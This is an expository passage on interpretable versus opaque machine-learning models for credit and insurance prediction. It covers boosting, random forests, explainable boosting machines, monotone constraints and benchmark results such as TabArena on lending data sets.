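Boosting builds its trees in sequence, each one fitted to the errors that remain. Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, set out the general method, and the popular packages XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are refinements of it. For default prediction it works on the log-odds scale, like logistic regression:

1. Start with the same prediction for everyone, the log-odds of the overall default rate.
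2. For each borrower, compute the current error $y - p$, where $y$ is 1 for a default and 0 otherwise, and $p$ is the predicted probability.
3. Fit a small tree to these errors.
4. Give each leaf the value $\sum (y-p) \,/ \sum p(1-p)$, summed over its borrowers, which is roughly the change in log-odds that would remove their average error.
5. Add a fraction of the new tree's output to the prediction, often 10% or less, and return to step 2.

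Suppose each of the four groups in the earlier example has 100 borrowers. There are 40 defaults in total, so the starting prediction is 10% for everyone. The group with both factors has 25 defaults instead of the predicted 10. Its leaf value is 15/9, or 1.67, and adding a tenth of that raises the group's predicted risk from 10% to 11.6%. For the other groups, the leaf value is −0.56 and the prediction drops to 9.5%. The next tree is fitted to the remaining errors, which are slightly smaller. After 50 rounds, the predictions are within 0.1 percentage points of the true 25% and 5%.

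This result depends on the trees having two levels. A tree with one split can use only one of the two factors, so after enough rounds boosting reaches the same 2.3%, 7.7%, 7.7% and 22.3% as the logistic regression. A tree's depth limits how many variables can interact, so trees of depth four allow interactions among at most four variables.

The small fraction in step 5, called the learning rate, limits the influence of each tree and its accidental splits, so boosting needs many trees. On Californian house prices, Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman found that random forests stopped improving after about 200 trees, while boosting with a learning rate of 0.05 was still improving at 1,000 and had a lower error. In detecting spam emails, boosting's 4.5% error was not significantly lower than the random forest's 4.88%.

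Unlike bagging, boosting can reduce systematic error, because each new tree is fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. Eventually only random error is left, and further trees start to fit that. Analysts therefore choose the number of trees by checking accuracy on rows not used for training. In a random forest, extra trees only add computing time.

### Why trees suit tables

For years, tree ensembles also beat neural networks on tabular data, although neural networks had long dominated image and text recognition. Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) confirmed this in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, using 45 data sets with at most 10,000 training rows each in the main comparison. Tree ensembles did better however much the neural networks were tuned. To find out why, the researchers altered the data and measured how the performance gap changed.

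The researchers began by smoothing the outcomes in the training data, so that similar rows had similar outcomes. This clearly reduced the tree ensembles' accuracy but made little difference to the neural networks', which suggests that the trees had been picking up real jumps and irregularities that the networks had missed. The researchers also removed the less important half of the columns. A boosted ensemble lost little accuracy, so many of those columns had contributed almost nothing. Adding columns of pure noise widened the trees' lead over simple neural networks.

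The most informative experiment randomly rotated the data, replacing every column with a mixture of all the columns. This loses no information, but income and age no longer have their own columns. After the rotation, the neural networks beat the trees. A tree splits on one column at a time, so it benefits when each column is meaningful by itself, as columns in a lender's table usually are.

Tree ensembles no longer lead the accuracy rankings for tabular data. *TabFM* (Kong, Louidor Ilan and colleagues, 2026) describes a tabular foundation model from Google, a large neural network pre-trained on many tables, all artificial in this case. It predicts on a new table by taking that table's labelled rows as input. On a benchmark of 51 data sets, no single tree ensemble makes the top twelve for either classification or regression. Several entries are automated systems that combine different kinds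 of model. With about 409 million parameters, TabFM is also far harder to read than any tree ensemble.

The explanations for why trees perform well have held up better than the ranking. Kong and colleagues still say that trees handle mixed column types, missing entries and irregular scales well. Their own network processes values within each column before combining information across columns, which is consistent with the rotation result.

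Being built from trees is evidently not enough to make a model good at irregular patterns, where small changes in the inputs cause abrupt changes in the outcome. *MultiTab* (Lee, Eo and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 models on 196 data sets, scoring each from 0 for the lowest error on a data set to 1 for the highest. As expected, simple neural networks did their worst on irregular data. But XGBoost also did relatively worse there, with an average score of 0.309 against 0.199 on regular data. Random forests did relatively better on irregular data, averaging 0.388 against 0.573 on regular data.

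### When a linear model does as well

Neither benchmark shows how often a lender could do without trees. Lee and colleagues included no linear model. Grinsztajn and colleagues excluded any data set on which a default linear or logistic regression came within 5% of both a neural network and a boosted ensemble, because they considered such data too easy. That makes sense for comparing trees with neural networks, but it removes the cases where a simple model would have been good enough.

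In principle, a linear model should predict as well as a tree ensemble, or better, when its assumptions are about right. Suppose the risk of default rises in a straight line from 5% to 25% over the range of some variable. A linear model can describe this exactly with two numbers, an intercept and a slope. A single tree that divides the range into four equal leaves is off by up to 2.5 percentage points at the edges of each leaf. An ensemble can smooth out the steps, but it has to learn from the data the straight-line shape that is built into the linear model.

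Trees learn unreliably from small data sets. If a lender has 800 borrowers, a tree with 16 leaves has an average of 50 borrowers per leaf. If the true default rate in a leaf is 5%, the standard error of the estimate from 50 borrowers is 3.1 percentage points. Logistic regression uses all 800 borrowers to estimate every coefficient. The number of defaults usually matters most, so a portfolio of 10,000 low-risk loans with 100 defaults provides less information than its size suggests.

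A weak signal causes similar trouble. If outcomes depend mostly on luck, the real differences between small groups of borrowers are slight, and many splits that look useful in the training data are accidents. Averaging and slow learning reduce the effect of these accidental splits, but they can't give an ensemble an advantage over a simpler model if there is no curve or interaction to find. This is close to Rudin's argument that noisy outcomes favour simple models.

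A lender cannot know beforehand whether the effects in its data are linear, so none of these conditions gives it a firm rule. The practical way to choose is to fit both kinds of model and compare them on test data.

### Why the result is hard to read

A single tree can be easy enough to read that an applicant could check its decision herself. Marton gives an example, grown on simulated data, that approves an applicant who has no existing loan with the bank, has a balance of at least 10,354.50 and is older than 26.5.

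A boosted ensemble of 200 trees of depth four can have 3,200 leaves, 16 per tree. At a minute per leaf, a validator would need more than 53 hours to read them all. She still would not know how the model treats any particular applicant, because each prediction adds up the values of 200 leaves, one from each tree, after as many as 800 yes-or-no tests.

A tree ensemble also uses the same variable repeatedly. *Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) describes a heart-disease model in which one measurement might appear in 30 trees, at 15 different thresholds and in combination with different variables each time. In a credit model, a late payment would have no single effect on the score. Its effect would depend on the applicant's income, credit use and anything else that shares a branch with late payments, and those branches would be scattered over dozens of trees.

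If every tree had only one split, the model would be readable despite its size and repetition. An analyst could collect all the splits on income, add up their values in each range between thresholds, and do the same for every other variable. The resulting points table would give exactly the same predictions as the 200 trees. Deeper trees can't be reduced to separate points for each variable, because the value in a leaf depends on a combination of several variables.

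Boosting makes an ensemble even harder to read because each tree corrects the errors left by the earlier ones, so its leaves mean little on their own. A branch that lowers the predicted risk for people with high incomes may only be correcting an earlier tree's overestimate. The algorithm never adjusts the earlier trees, as Friedman noted when he described the method. Krishnamoorthy sees this as an important source of opacity because it scatters related logic across the ensemble, and proposes an alternative in which each variable may appear in only one tree.

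Unlike boosted trees, each tree in a random forest predicts the outcome by itself. But these trees are usually much deeper, and any one of them is a poor guide to how the forest predicts. In Breiman's German credit data, the forest was much more accurate than its individual trees, so it must often have disagreed with them. Rodríguez-Salas (2025) argues more generally in *Symbolic Branch Networks* that an ensemble's behaviour comes from many dissimilar parts together, which limits how far anyone can trace a decision to one compact structure.

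Even a validator who understood all 3,200 leaves would have to start again when the bank retrained the model, because averaging stabilizes the predictions but not the individual trees. With a scorecard, she can compare the old and new versions and see that one late payment now lowers the score by 24 points instead of 21. But tree 57 in the old ensemble has no counterpart in the new one, so she can compare the two models' predictions but not their rules.

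### What importance scores leave out

Friedman described boosted trees as "interpretable" in the summary of his paper, which also offered tools for interpreting them. Breiman called the mechanism of forests "impenetrable" to simple interpretation, but he too proposed a way to measure how much each variable matters. Most software for tree ensembles now reports some kind of importance score.

The most common measure of a variable's importance adds up how much its splits improved the fit across all the trees. Breiman's alternative, permutation importance, uses the rows that each tree's bootstrap sample left out. For each tree, the software shuffles one variable's values among those rows and records how much accuracy falls. When Breiman predicted the party of 435 members of Congress from their votes on 16 issues, shuffling the votes on one issue tripled the error. The votes on that issue alone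 predicted party about as well as the votes on all 16.

Split-based scores can be arbitrary even in a simple case. In the example with four groups, late payments and job changes play identical roles, but the first split reduces squared error by only half as much as the second. The variable used second therefore gets twice the importance, and only a tie-break in the software determines which variable that is. A random forest would average this out over many trees, but boosting without randomness could repeat the same choice in every round.

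Permutation importance can be misleading when variables carry the same information. In diabetes data, Breiman found that variable 2 had by far the highest score, followed by variables 8 and 6. A forest using only variable 2 had an error of 29.7%. Adding variable 8 lowered the error only to 29.4%, but adding the lower-ranked variable 6 instead lowered it to 26.4%. Variable 8 had scored well largely because it overlapped with variable 2. A bank that kept only its two highest-scoring variables could likewise miss a more accurate pair.

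Shuffling a variable measures how much the finished model relies on it, not how much accuracy the bank would lose by dropping the variable and retraining. The retrained model could often get the same information from other columns, as Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman point out. A variable's importance also depends on the method. On the spam data, boosting ignored some variables, while the random forest used them all because its random selection gives every variable a chance.

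Even better scores of either kind would not show whether a higher value of a variable raises or lowers the risk, where the thresholds are, or which variables interact. Each score is also an average over the whole data set, so every refused applicant would get the same list. To explain a particular refusal, the lender has to use another method, such as Shapley values.

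## Additive and constrained models that stay readable

A lender can restrict the trees before training instead of explaining the ensemble afterwards. If each tree may use only one variable, the ensemble reduces to one set of points per variable, as with one-split trees. Weaker restrictions leave the model opaque but prevent some of its stranger predictions.

### Curves instead of coefficients

Statisticians had additive models long before boosting. Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani introduced the generalised additive model in 1986:

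$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j)$$

Here $E[y]$ is the expected outcome, which for a loan is the probability of default. The link function $g$ puts it on a scale where effects add up, usually the log-odds. Each $f_j$ is a curve whose height is the amount that variable $j$ adds to the total. In logistic regression every curve is a straight line, and in a scorecard it is a step function with a few steps chosen by an analyst. Insurers often use the logarithm for $g$, so that effects multiply. A curve height of 0.1 then raises the expected claim by about 10.5%.

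Separate curves can't represent an interaction, so the extended model adds terms for a limited set $S$ of pairs:

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{(j,k)\in S} f_{jk}(x_j, x_k)$$

An analyst can draw each pair term as a heatmap, with one variable on each axis and colour showing the term's contribution to the prediction. *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (Krúpová, Rachdi and Guibert, 2025) shows one for driver age and vehicle age. Very young drivers in very old cars have costlier claims than the separate curves for the two variables would suggest.

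### How an explainable boosting machine learns

Early additive models used smooth curves. The best-known modern version, the explainable boosting machine (EBM), builds its curves from trees. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, released the first implementation, a free software package from Microsoft. The training is gradient boosting as described earlier, except that each tree may use only one variable:

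1. Cut each variable into bins with roughly equal numbers of borrowers, and start with every curve flat at zero.
2. Fit a tiny tree to the current errors using only the first variable, and add a small fraction of its output to that variable's curve.
3. Do the same for the second variable, then the third, and so on, returning to the first after the last, until predictions for held-out borrowers no longer improve.

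The settings are extreme by the standards of ordinary boosting. In InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor*, the version for numerical outcomes, each tree has two leaves by default, the learning rate is 0.04, and training can run for up to 25,000 rounds. The software repeats this training on 16 different subsamples and averages the curves. With ten variables, that could produce four million trees. The finished model still has only ten curves, because the software adds each tree to its variable's curve and then discards the tree.

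Small steps in a fixed rotation also affect how the model divides an effect among correlated variables. Suppose two yes-or-no columns are exact copies, and each step removes 4% of the remaining error. The column updated first gets 51% of the effect and its copy gets 49%. With a learning rate of 1, the first column would get the whole effect. The lasso might keep either column.

The software no longer quite works this way. Since February 2024, its default has been to add ten "greedy" steps for each step in the rotation. A greedy step goes to whichever variable currently helps most. InterpretML warns that this can change the curves. It presumably also makes the sharing between correlated variables less even. Analysts can switch the greedy steps off.

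Caruana (2020), a lecture by one of the method's designers, explains that the software searches for pairs of variables after fitting the curves. It freezes the curves, computes the errors they leave, and ranks all possible pairs by how well each accounts for those errors. The analyst decides how many pairs to keep, and the same slow boosting then fits them. The default is 90% of the number of variables, or about 280 of the 48,516 possible pairs in the Federal Reserve's data. Because the search evaluates two variables together, it should also catch interactions in which neither variable looks useful alone, which a greedy tree misses.

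### Reading a prediction

To score an applicant, the lender looks up the height of each curve at her values and adds them to the intercept. Suppose 7% of past borrowers defaulted, so the intercept is about −2.59. Her late payment adds 0.80, her heavy use of credit 0.55 and her low income 0.20, while her long-standing account subtracts 0.14. The total is −1.18, which corresponds to a default risk of 23.5%.

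The reasons for a refusal are then the features with the largest positive heights, here the late payment and the credit use. These reasons are exact, because the lender used the same numbers to make the decision. Each curve averages zero over the training data, so the heights compare her with the average past borrower. To compare her with applicants who only just passed, the lender could subtract their average heights instead. Unlike a tree ensemble, an EBM without pair terms therefore fits both methods that the commentary on Regulation B approves.

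Pair terms make the model more accurate but complicate the reading. In the earlier example with late payments and job changes, curves alone give the same wrong answers as logistic regression. One pair term, fitted after the curves, corrects all four:

| Group | Intercept | Late payment | Job change | Pair term | Total | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither factor | −2.49 | −0.62 | −0.62 | +0.79 | −2.94 | 5% |
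| Late payment only | −2.49 | +0.62 | −0.62 | −0.46 | −2.95 | 5% |
| Job change only | −2.49 | −0.62 | +0.62 | −0.46 | −2.95 | 5% |
| Both | −2.49 | +0.62 | +0.62 | +0.15 | −1.10 | 25% |

For a borrower who hasn't changed jobs, a late payment makes no difference to the predicted odds of default, because the pair term cancels the effect shown in the late-payment curve. Someone who looked only at that curve would conclude that a late payment multiplies the odds by about 3.5. An intercept of −2.94, two flat curves and a single pair entry of +1.85 for borrowers with both factors would give the same predictions and be much easier to read, but nothing in the training favors that version. Krúpová and colleagues acknowledge that adding pair terms can change what a variable's own curve appears to show, and point to a standard way of dividing effects between curves and pairs. Following that standard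 determines which version to print, but a validator still has to read the curves and heatmaps together.

### Where readability fails

The simplest way for an additive model to become unreadable is to have too many terms, each with its own chart. With 312 variables and the default number of pairs, a validator would face about 590 charts. At a minute each, reading them would take about ten hours, compared with more than 53 hours for the 3,200 leaves of the boosted ensemble described earlier. She would at least have seen the whole model by the end, but nobody can keep 590 charts in mind. In *Explainable Boosting Machines with Sparsity*, Greenwell, Dahlmann and Dhoble (2023) propose running the lasso on the finished terms to reweight them and drop the less useful ones.

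Correlation is a more serious problem, because it can make even a short model misleading. When one variable's curve is nearly a sum of curves in the other variables, which statisticians call concurvity, the model can add some amount to the first and subtract it from the rest with almost no change to its predictions. As with the coefficients of income and credit limit earlier, two large effects may cancel. Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, reduce these cancelling effects by penalising correlation between the fitted curves, and report little loss of accuracy.

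A penalty still cannot identify which variable the outcome depends on. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, built artificial data in which the outcome depended directly on variables 1, 5 and 6, and variable 5 was almost exactly the square of variable 3. An additive neural network had an RMSE of 0.528 with the three correct variables and 0.539 with variable 3 in place of variable 5. Results varied by about 0.01 between runs, so an analyst could easily have picked the wrong set. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving experts several equally good models instead of one. That would help a bank's modelling team, but a refusal notice has to be based on the one model the bank used.

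Curves built from trees are also jagged, and some of the steps are noise. If 105,000 borrowers fill 1,024 bins, each bin holds about 100 people. At a default rate of 6.7%, about seven of them default, and the standard error of the bin's rate is 2.5 percentage points. Each tree pools neighbouring bins, and averaging smooths the curve further, but a validator may still see risk dip between incomes of 4,100 and 4,300 and not know whether the dip is real. The software draws error bars from its repeated runs, but these probably understate the uncertainty because all the runs draw on the same borrowers. Smoother curves can miss genuine jumps.

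Pair terms cannot fully describe an interaction of three or more variables. Suppose three risk factors divide borrowers into eight equal groups, and the risk is 25% for borrowers with all three factors and 5% for everyone else. A model with every single-variable curve and every pair term predicts 23.8% for borrowers with all three factors, 3.8% for those with one, and 6.2% for those with none or two. The errors are only 1.2 percentage points, but a lender with a 6% cut-off would wrongly refuse half of all borrowers. The software does allow three-way terms, but Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025) note in *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* that it leaves them out of its charts of the whole model.

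How much this matters depends on the data. When Krúpová and colleagues broke down one XGBoost prediction of claim cost, some contributions involved interactions of up to eight variables. These interactions brought no visible gain in accuracy. On the test data, XGBoost had an RMSE of 2,006, against 2,004 for the EBM with pairwise interactions and 2,010 for the EBM without them. A conventional pricing formula with bands taken from the EBM's curves had an RMSE of 2,011. The differences are too small to rank the models, and two significance tests disagreed about whether XGBoost or the EBM without pairwise interactions was better. The data came from one insurer and covered a short list of chosen variables, so comparisons across many data sets are a better guide to the size of the accuracy gap.

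### Monotone constraints

A lender that wants to keep its ensemble can at least stop it from behaving absurdly. An unconstrained ensemble may give a lower risk to an applicant with four missed payments than to an otherwise identical one with three, because of a few lucky borrowers in the training data. A monotone constraint forbids this. For a variable $x_j$ that may only raise the risk, the model $F$ must satisfy

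$$F(x_j', x_{\text{rest}}) \ge F(x_j, x_{\text{rest}}) \quad \text{whenever } x_j' > x_j$$

for every combination of the other variables. XGBoost and LightGBM enforce the rule while growing each tree. They reject any split on missed payments that would give the higher side a lower value, and they put bounds on the leaves further down so that later splits cannot undo the ordering. If no tree ever falls as missed payments rise, their sum cannot fall either.

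Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, measured how much monotonicity constraints reduce performance on five public data sets, four on personal credit and one on company bankruptcies. He trained XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost with and without constraints, using the same training and test rows and the same grid of settings. He constrained only the variables whose direction of effect was clear from economic reasoning, earlier research and the training data. The loss is the percentage by which the constraints lower the AUC, so a 1% loss would take an AUC of 0.850 to 0.8415. He also measured the change in the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, where an increase means worse probabilities.

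| Data set | Training rows | Constrained variables | AUC cost | Brier cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Polish Bankruptcy | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 12.9% |
| Taiwan Credit | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Lending Club | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% |

These are averages over the three packages. The individual AUC results ranged from a gain of 0.5% to a loss of 2.9%, and 10 of the 15 differed detectably from zero. The gain came from CatBoost on the German data, where the test set had only 300 borrowers, so it could easily be due to chance.

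Koklev concludes that constraints barely reduce performance on large data sets and reduce it most where many variables are constrained relative to the number of rows. The first conclusion looks solid for portfolios like these. The second rests largely on the Polish data, which also differ from the other data sets because they cover companies and have only about 350 bankruptcies to learn from. On the Polish data, constraints made the ranking modestly worse but the predicted probabilities much worse, as measured by the Brier score. That should concern any bank that uses its predicted probabilities to set prices or capital.

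As a check, he reversed the direction of every constraint in XGBoost. The average AUC loss rose from 0.9% to 8.6%, and on Give Me Some Credit it reached 21.2%. So the constraints bind, and most of the chosen directions were right. On the Polish data, the wrong directions lowered AUC only 1.6 times as much as the right ones, which suggests that many of those financial ratios don't have a simple one-way effect on bankruptcy.

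A constrained ensemble can guarantee that an extra missed payment never helps an applicant, which replaces one of the checks a validator would make on a regression coefficient. But she still cannot read the rest of the model, and the lender needs a separate method to explain a refusal.

The monotonicity guarantee also applies only when the other variables are held fixed. A model that cannot lower its risk estimate as 30-day delays increase might lower it as 60-day delays increase instead. InterpretML's documentation gives this as a reason not to constrain an EBM during training, since the effect the constraint forbids can shift to a correlated variable, where it is hard to see. It recommends training without the constraint and then replacing the finished curve with the nearest one that never falls. Any pair terms containing that variable must also be removed, because their heatmaps can reverse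 the direction of the curve.

### Sparse trees with better splits

A single small tree is readable without charts, but its accuracy is poor, partly because its splits are chosen greedily. Optimal tree methods search for the tree that minimises prediction error plus a fixed penalty per leaf. The search becomes very slow as data sets grow, particularly if each leaf contains a linear formula instead of a single number.

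*CLARITree* (Wang, McTavish and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a group that includes Rudin, describes a shortcut for building trees. For every possible split, the algorithm uses a fast greedy method to complete the rest of the tree, and it keeps the split whose completed tree is best. It then repeats the search within each branch. This lookahead finds pairs of splits that are useful only together. With a ten-minute limit and trees at most four levels deep, CLARITree had the best test result on all five of the larger data sets among the 16 tested. It explained 75% of the variation in Californian house prices, compared with 73% for the greedy version and 70% for an optimal method that ran out of time. On the smaller data sets it mostly tied with the optimal method.

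The comparison covered only other trees with linear formulas, so it does not show how close CLARITree comes to an ensemble's accuracy. These trees are also less simple than they look. A tree with four levels can have 16 leaves, and on a data set with 21 continuous variables, each leaf can have 21 coefficients and an intercept, for a total of 352 numbers. The formulas stay long because they use a ridge penalty, which, unlike the lasso, does not set coefficients to zero.

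### A new linear model for each case

In *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026) use a tabular foundation model to write a separate formula for each applicant. Their method, TICL³, first fits one sparse linear model to the foundation model's predictions for all the training rows. For a new applicant, it finds the 400 past cases that the foundation model represents most similarly and fits a second linear model to the first model's errors on those cases. Adding the two sets of coefficients gives the formula that makes the prediction. A variable's contribution is its coefficient times the difference between the applicant's value and the average.

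TICL³ was on average 1.1 percentage points less accurate than the foundation model behind it across 386 classification tests, each with at most 1,600 training rows. It beat CatBoost in 266 of the tests (69%). These results are impressive for a linear formula, but tests this small don't show how it would perform on a bank's full loan book.

The explanations are weaker than the accuracy. Eisenberg and colleagues tested the explanations on four artificial problems where they knew which variables had produced each outcome, and scored how well the explanations matched those variables from 0 to 1. TICL³ averaged 0.54, the best of the readable methods. LIME, a post-hoc method that fits a simple model around one prediction, averaged about 0.71 when applied directly to the foundation model.

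The formula also leaves out part of the calculation. An applicant's income may affect which 400 cases the network selects, and therefore every coefficient, even if the coefficient on income itself is zero. A small change in the applicant's data can bring in different cases and change the explanation abruptly. A validator has no single rule to read, because each applicant gets a different formula and a large neural network chooses the similar cases. TICL³ gives each applicant a readable formula, but the model as a whole is opaque by the standard used for scorecards and EBMs.

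## How large the accuracy gap is in benchmarks and in credit data

How much accuracy a lender gives up for readability depends on which readable model it chooses. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 kinds of model on 51 data sets, including Give Me Some Credit, the public data on which Koklev also tested monotone constraints. On that data set, a linear model had an AUC of 0.841, an explainable boosting machine (EBM) 0.865, and LightGBM, a boosted tree ensemble, 0.867. The ensemble therefore beat the linear model by 0.026 but the EBM by only 0.002. A supporter of ensembles could accurately cite the first gap, and a supporter of Rudin the second.

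### Comparisons of readable and opaque models

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an older finding by the statistician David Hand that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a widely used collection of data sets. If predictive power means the improvement over guessing, the linear model on Give Me Some Credit has 93% of LightGBM's. The missing 7% can still cost a lender a lot of money.

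The choice among readable models matters too. Billa and colleagues compared only readable methods, on 216 data sets. They count sixteen methods, nine for numerical outcomes and seven for yes-or-no outcomes, with four counted in both groups. They tuned every method on every data set, trying up to 50 settings, but kept the models small. Decision trees, for example, could have at most six levels.

For numerical outcomes, the EBM was the most accurate, followed by symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data. Linear models were near the bottom because they fit only straight-line relationships. Sparsity did little harm, since the lasso was no less accurate than ordinary linear regression. For yes-or-no outcomes, the EBM had a slight lead, naive Bayes (a very simple probability model) did badly, and the other methods' results overlapped too much to rank. Billa and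 colleagues could not predict which method would win from a data set's size, noise or class balance. An insurer that predicts claim costs with a linear formula therefore probably gives up more accuracy than a lender that predicts default with one.

In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven other common models, including opaque ones, on 20 data sets. They tuned every model, for a total of 68,500 runs, and found "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability. This is a modest claim, because opaque models could perform better on most data sets without the trade-off being strict. It also doesn't specify how much accuracy a firm would lose by choosing an additive model on a data set where an opaque one performs better.

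Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, gives results for each data set. The paper proposes a compact model, in two versions, with a cap on the number of terms and simple patterns a reviewer would have to read. Its rivals were XGBoost, LightGBM, the EBM and RuleFit, which fits a lasso to rules taken from trees. There were 40 yes-or-no tasks, but 16 of them were artificial and designed to contain particular interactions, so the 24 real data sets are the better guide for a lender:

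| Model | Mean AUC, 24 real data sets | Mean number of components |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.909 | 3,051 leaves |
| EBM | 0.908 | 2,278 table cells |
| XGBoost | 0.908 | 1,674 leaves |
| RuleFit | 0.900 | 133 rules and terms |
| Compact model, two versions | 0.898 and 0.900 | 134 and 140 patterns and terms |

On average, the EBM scored 0.14 points lower than LightGBM and no lower than XGBoost. Models about a sixteenth of the EBM's size scored roughly a further point lower. The component counts are only a rough guide to readability, since a cell is one step on a labelled curve or heatmap, while a leaf makes sense only together with all the other trees. Still, the EBM contained more numbers than XGBoost, and a bank that wants a model short enough to print on a page or two would have to accept the smaller models' lower score.

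The average of 0.14 points also combines large differences in both directions. On wine-quality data, LightGBM had an AUC of 0.910 and the EBM 0.857. On a set of speech sounds, the AUCs were 0.961 and 0.926. The EBM made up most of this difference on small medical data sets, especially one with 155 hepatitis patients, where it led by 6.2 points. Without that data set, LightGBM's average lead would triple to 0.4 points. That is still small, but an average that depends so heavily on one tiny data set is a poor guide to how much accuracy any particular firm would lose.

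Krishnamoorthy tuned every model, but only lightly. XGBoost and LightGBM each had eight settings with at most 200 trees, and the EBM had four settings with five pairwise interaction terms. More tuning might have helped any of them. The study also had no plain linear model, so it compares ensembles only with the stronger interpretable models.

### Where the models stand in TabArena

TabArena includes all three kinds of model and tunes them much more thoroughly. Erickson and colleagues reviewed 1,053 data sets by hand and kept 51 that represent real prediction tasks, with between 500 and 250,000 training rows. According to *Position* (2026), 30 have yes-or-no outcomes, 8 have several classes and 13 have numerical outcomes. For most kinds of model, including the EBM and the linear model, the researchers tried the default settings and 200 random alternatives. They also tested a weighted average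 of the best versions, which usually predicts better than any single version.

The leaderboard uses Elo ratings, a system from chess. The ratings depend on how often one model beats another across the data sets, and a lead of 400 means an expected win rate of 91%. A random forest with default settings has a rating of 1,000 by definition. Erickson and colleagues also report how much lower the best model's error was, on average, than each model's own. For yes-or-no outcomes, the error is 1 minus the AUC. These are the results for the averaged versions:

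| Model | Elo | Average shortfall from the best model |
|---|---|---|
| RealMLP (neural network) | 1,569 | 6.4% |
| TabM (neural network) | 1,552 | 6.7% |
| LightGBM | 1,532 | 8.3% |
| CatBoost | 1,489 | 7.6% |
| XGBoost | 1,446 | 9.1% |
| EBM | 1,292 | 14.4% |
| Random forest | 1,201 | 14.9% |
| Linear model | 919 | 30.6% |

The EBM's rating is closer to LightGBM's than to the linear model's, and it is higher than that of the random forest, which is opaque. At these ratings, LightGBM should beat the EBM on about 80% of data sets, which is too often to dismiss as noise, and the EBM should beat the linear model on about 90%.

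But Elo counts a win by 0.2 AUC points the same as a win by 20. The size of the gap matters more to a lender, and the EBM's largest gaps are on data that are nothing like loan data. Its typical error was 18% larger than LightGBM's in predicting diamond prices, 23% larger for Miami house prices and 33% larger for the noise made by an aerofoil. Among the yes-or-no tasks, it trailed by 3.8 AUC points in predicting whether drivers would accept a coupon.

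Most of these outcomes follow closely from the inputs. A diamond's weight, cut and colour largely determine its price, so a model that captures every interaction can be much more accurate than a simple one. Loan defaults depend much more on chance. Rudin argues that noise favours simple models, and TabArena's credit data fit that argument rather well.

### Credit and insurance data

TabArena has results for several public data sets from lending and insurance. The last column of this table gives the better of two tabular foundation models, the large pre-trained networks introduced earlier:

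| Data set | Linear | EBM | LightGBM | Foundation model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.867 | 0.866 |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.785 | 0.788 |
| Home equity credit lines | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.799 | 0.801 |
| German credit | 0.780 | 0.787 | 0.796 | 0.792 |
| Insurance purchases | 0.736 | 0.761 | 0.761 | 0.773 |

On four of the five data sets, the EBM closes more than 90% of the gap between the linear model and LightGBM. The exception is the German data set, which covers only 1,000 borrowers. The AUC there varies by about 0.02 between test samples, so a difference of 0.009 means little. Both models are much closer to the best model of any kind for lenders and insurers than a general ranking suggests. The EBM falls short of it by 1% to 5% on these data sets, compared with 14.4% across the whole benchmark. The linear model falls short by 7% to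 17%, compared with 30.6%.

The EBM figures come from averaging several EBMs, which would be hard to interpret as one model. The averaging hardly affects the comparison, because a single EBM with default settings scored 0.864 instead of 0.865 on Give Me Some Credit and 0.783 instead of 0.784 on the Taiwanese data.

Linear models fall further behind EBMs and boosted trees when the target is an amount of money. In predicting healthcare insurance expenses, the linear model had an RMSE of 6,085, the EBM 4,499 and LightGBM 4,512. The difference between the EBM and LightGBM is far smaller than the variation between test samples, but the linear model's error is about 35% larger than either. This agrees with the car insurance data described earlier, where XGBoost and the EBM predicted claim costs about equally well. The EBM, rather than a linear model, is therefore a good alternative for an insurer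 that rejects ensembles.

Part of the linear model's deficit comes from how its inputs were prepared. Poretschkin's two banded scorecards reached about 0.85 on what appears to be the same credit data, compared with 0.841 for TabArena's linear model. The test samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that ordinary banding closes around a third of the gap to LightGBM. A lender that already has a well-made scorecard should expect a smaller gain from an ensemble than a benchmark against plain logistic regression implies.

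Figures from different benchmarks are also hard to compare because, as Erickson and colleagues found, benchmarks often use one name for data with different variables or even different outcomes. On home equity credit lines, Krishnamoorthy reports AUCs of about 0.92 for XGBoost, LightGBM and the EBM, but the same models score about 0.80 in TabArena. The two studies almost certainly used different versions of the task. Comparisons between models within one study are safer. In Krishnamoorthy's version, the EBM was also within 0.2 points of both ensembles, and on the Taiwanese data all three models scored 0.783.

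### A lender with a larger gap

Public data sets are old, and many researchers have tuned their methods on them. *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) used 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe, where 15.2% of borrowers defaulted within twelve months. A regularised logistic regression (one with a penalty on its coefficients) had an AUC of 0.734, and a neural network had an AUC of 0.792. This gap of 5.8 points is larger than any difference between the linear model and LightGBM in the table above.

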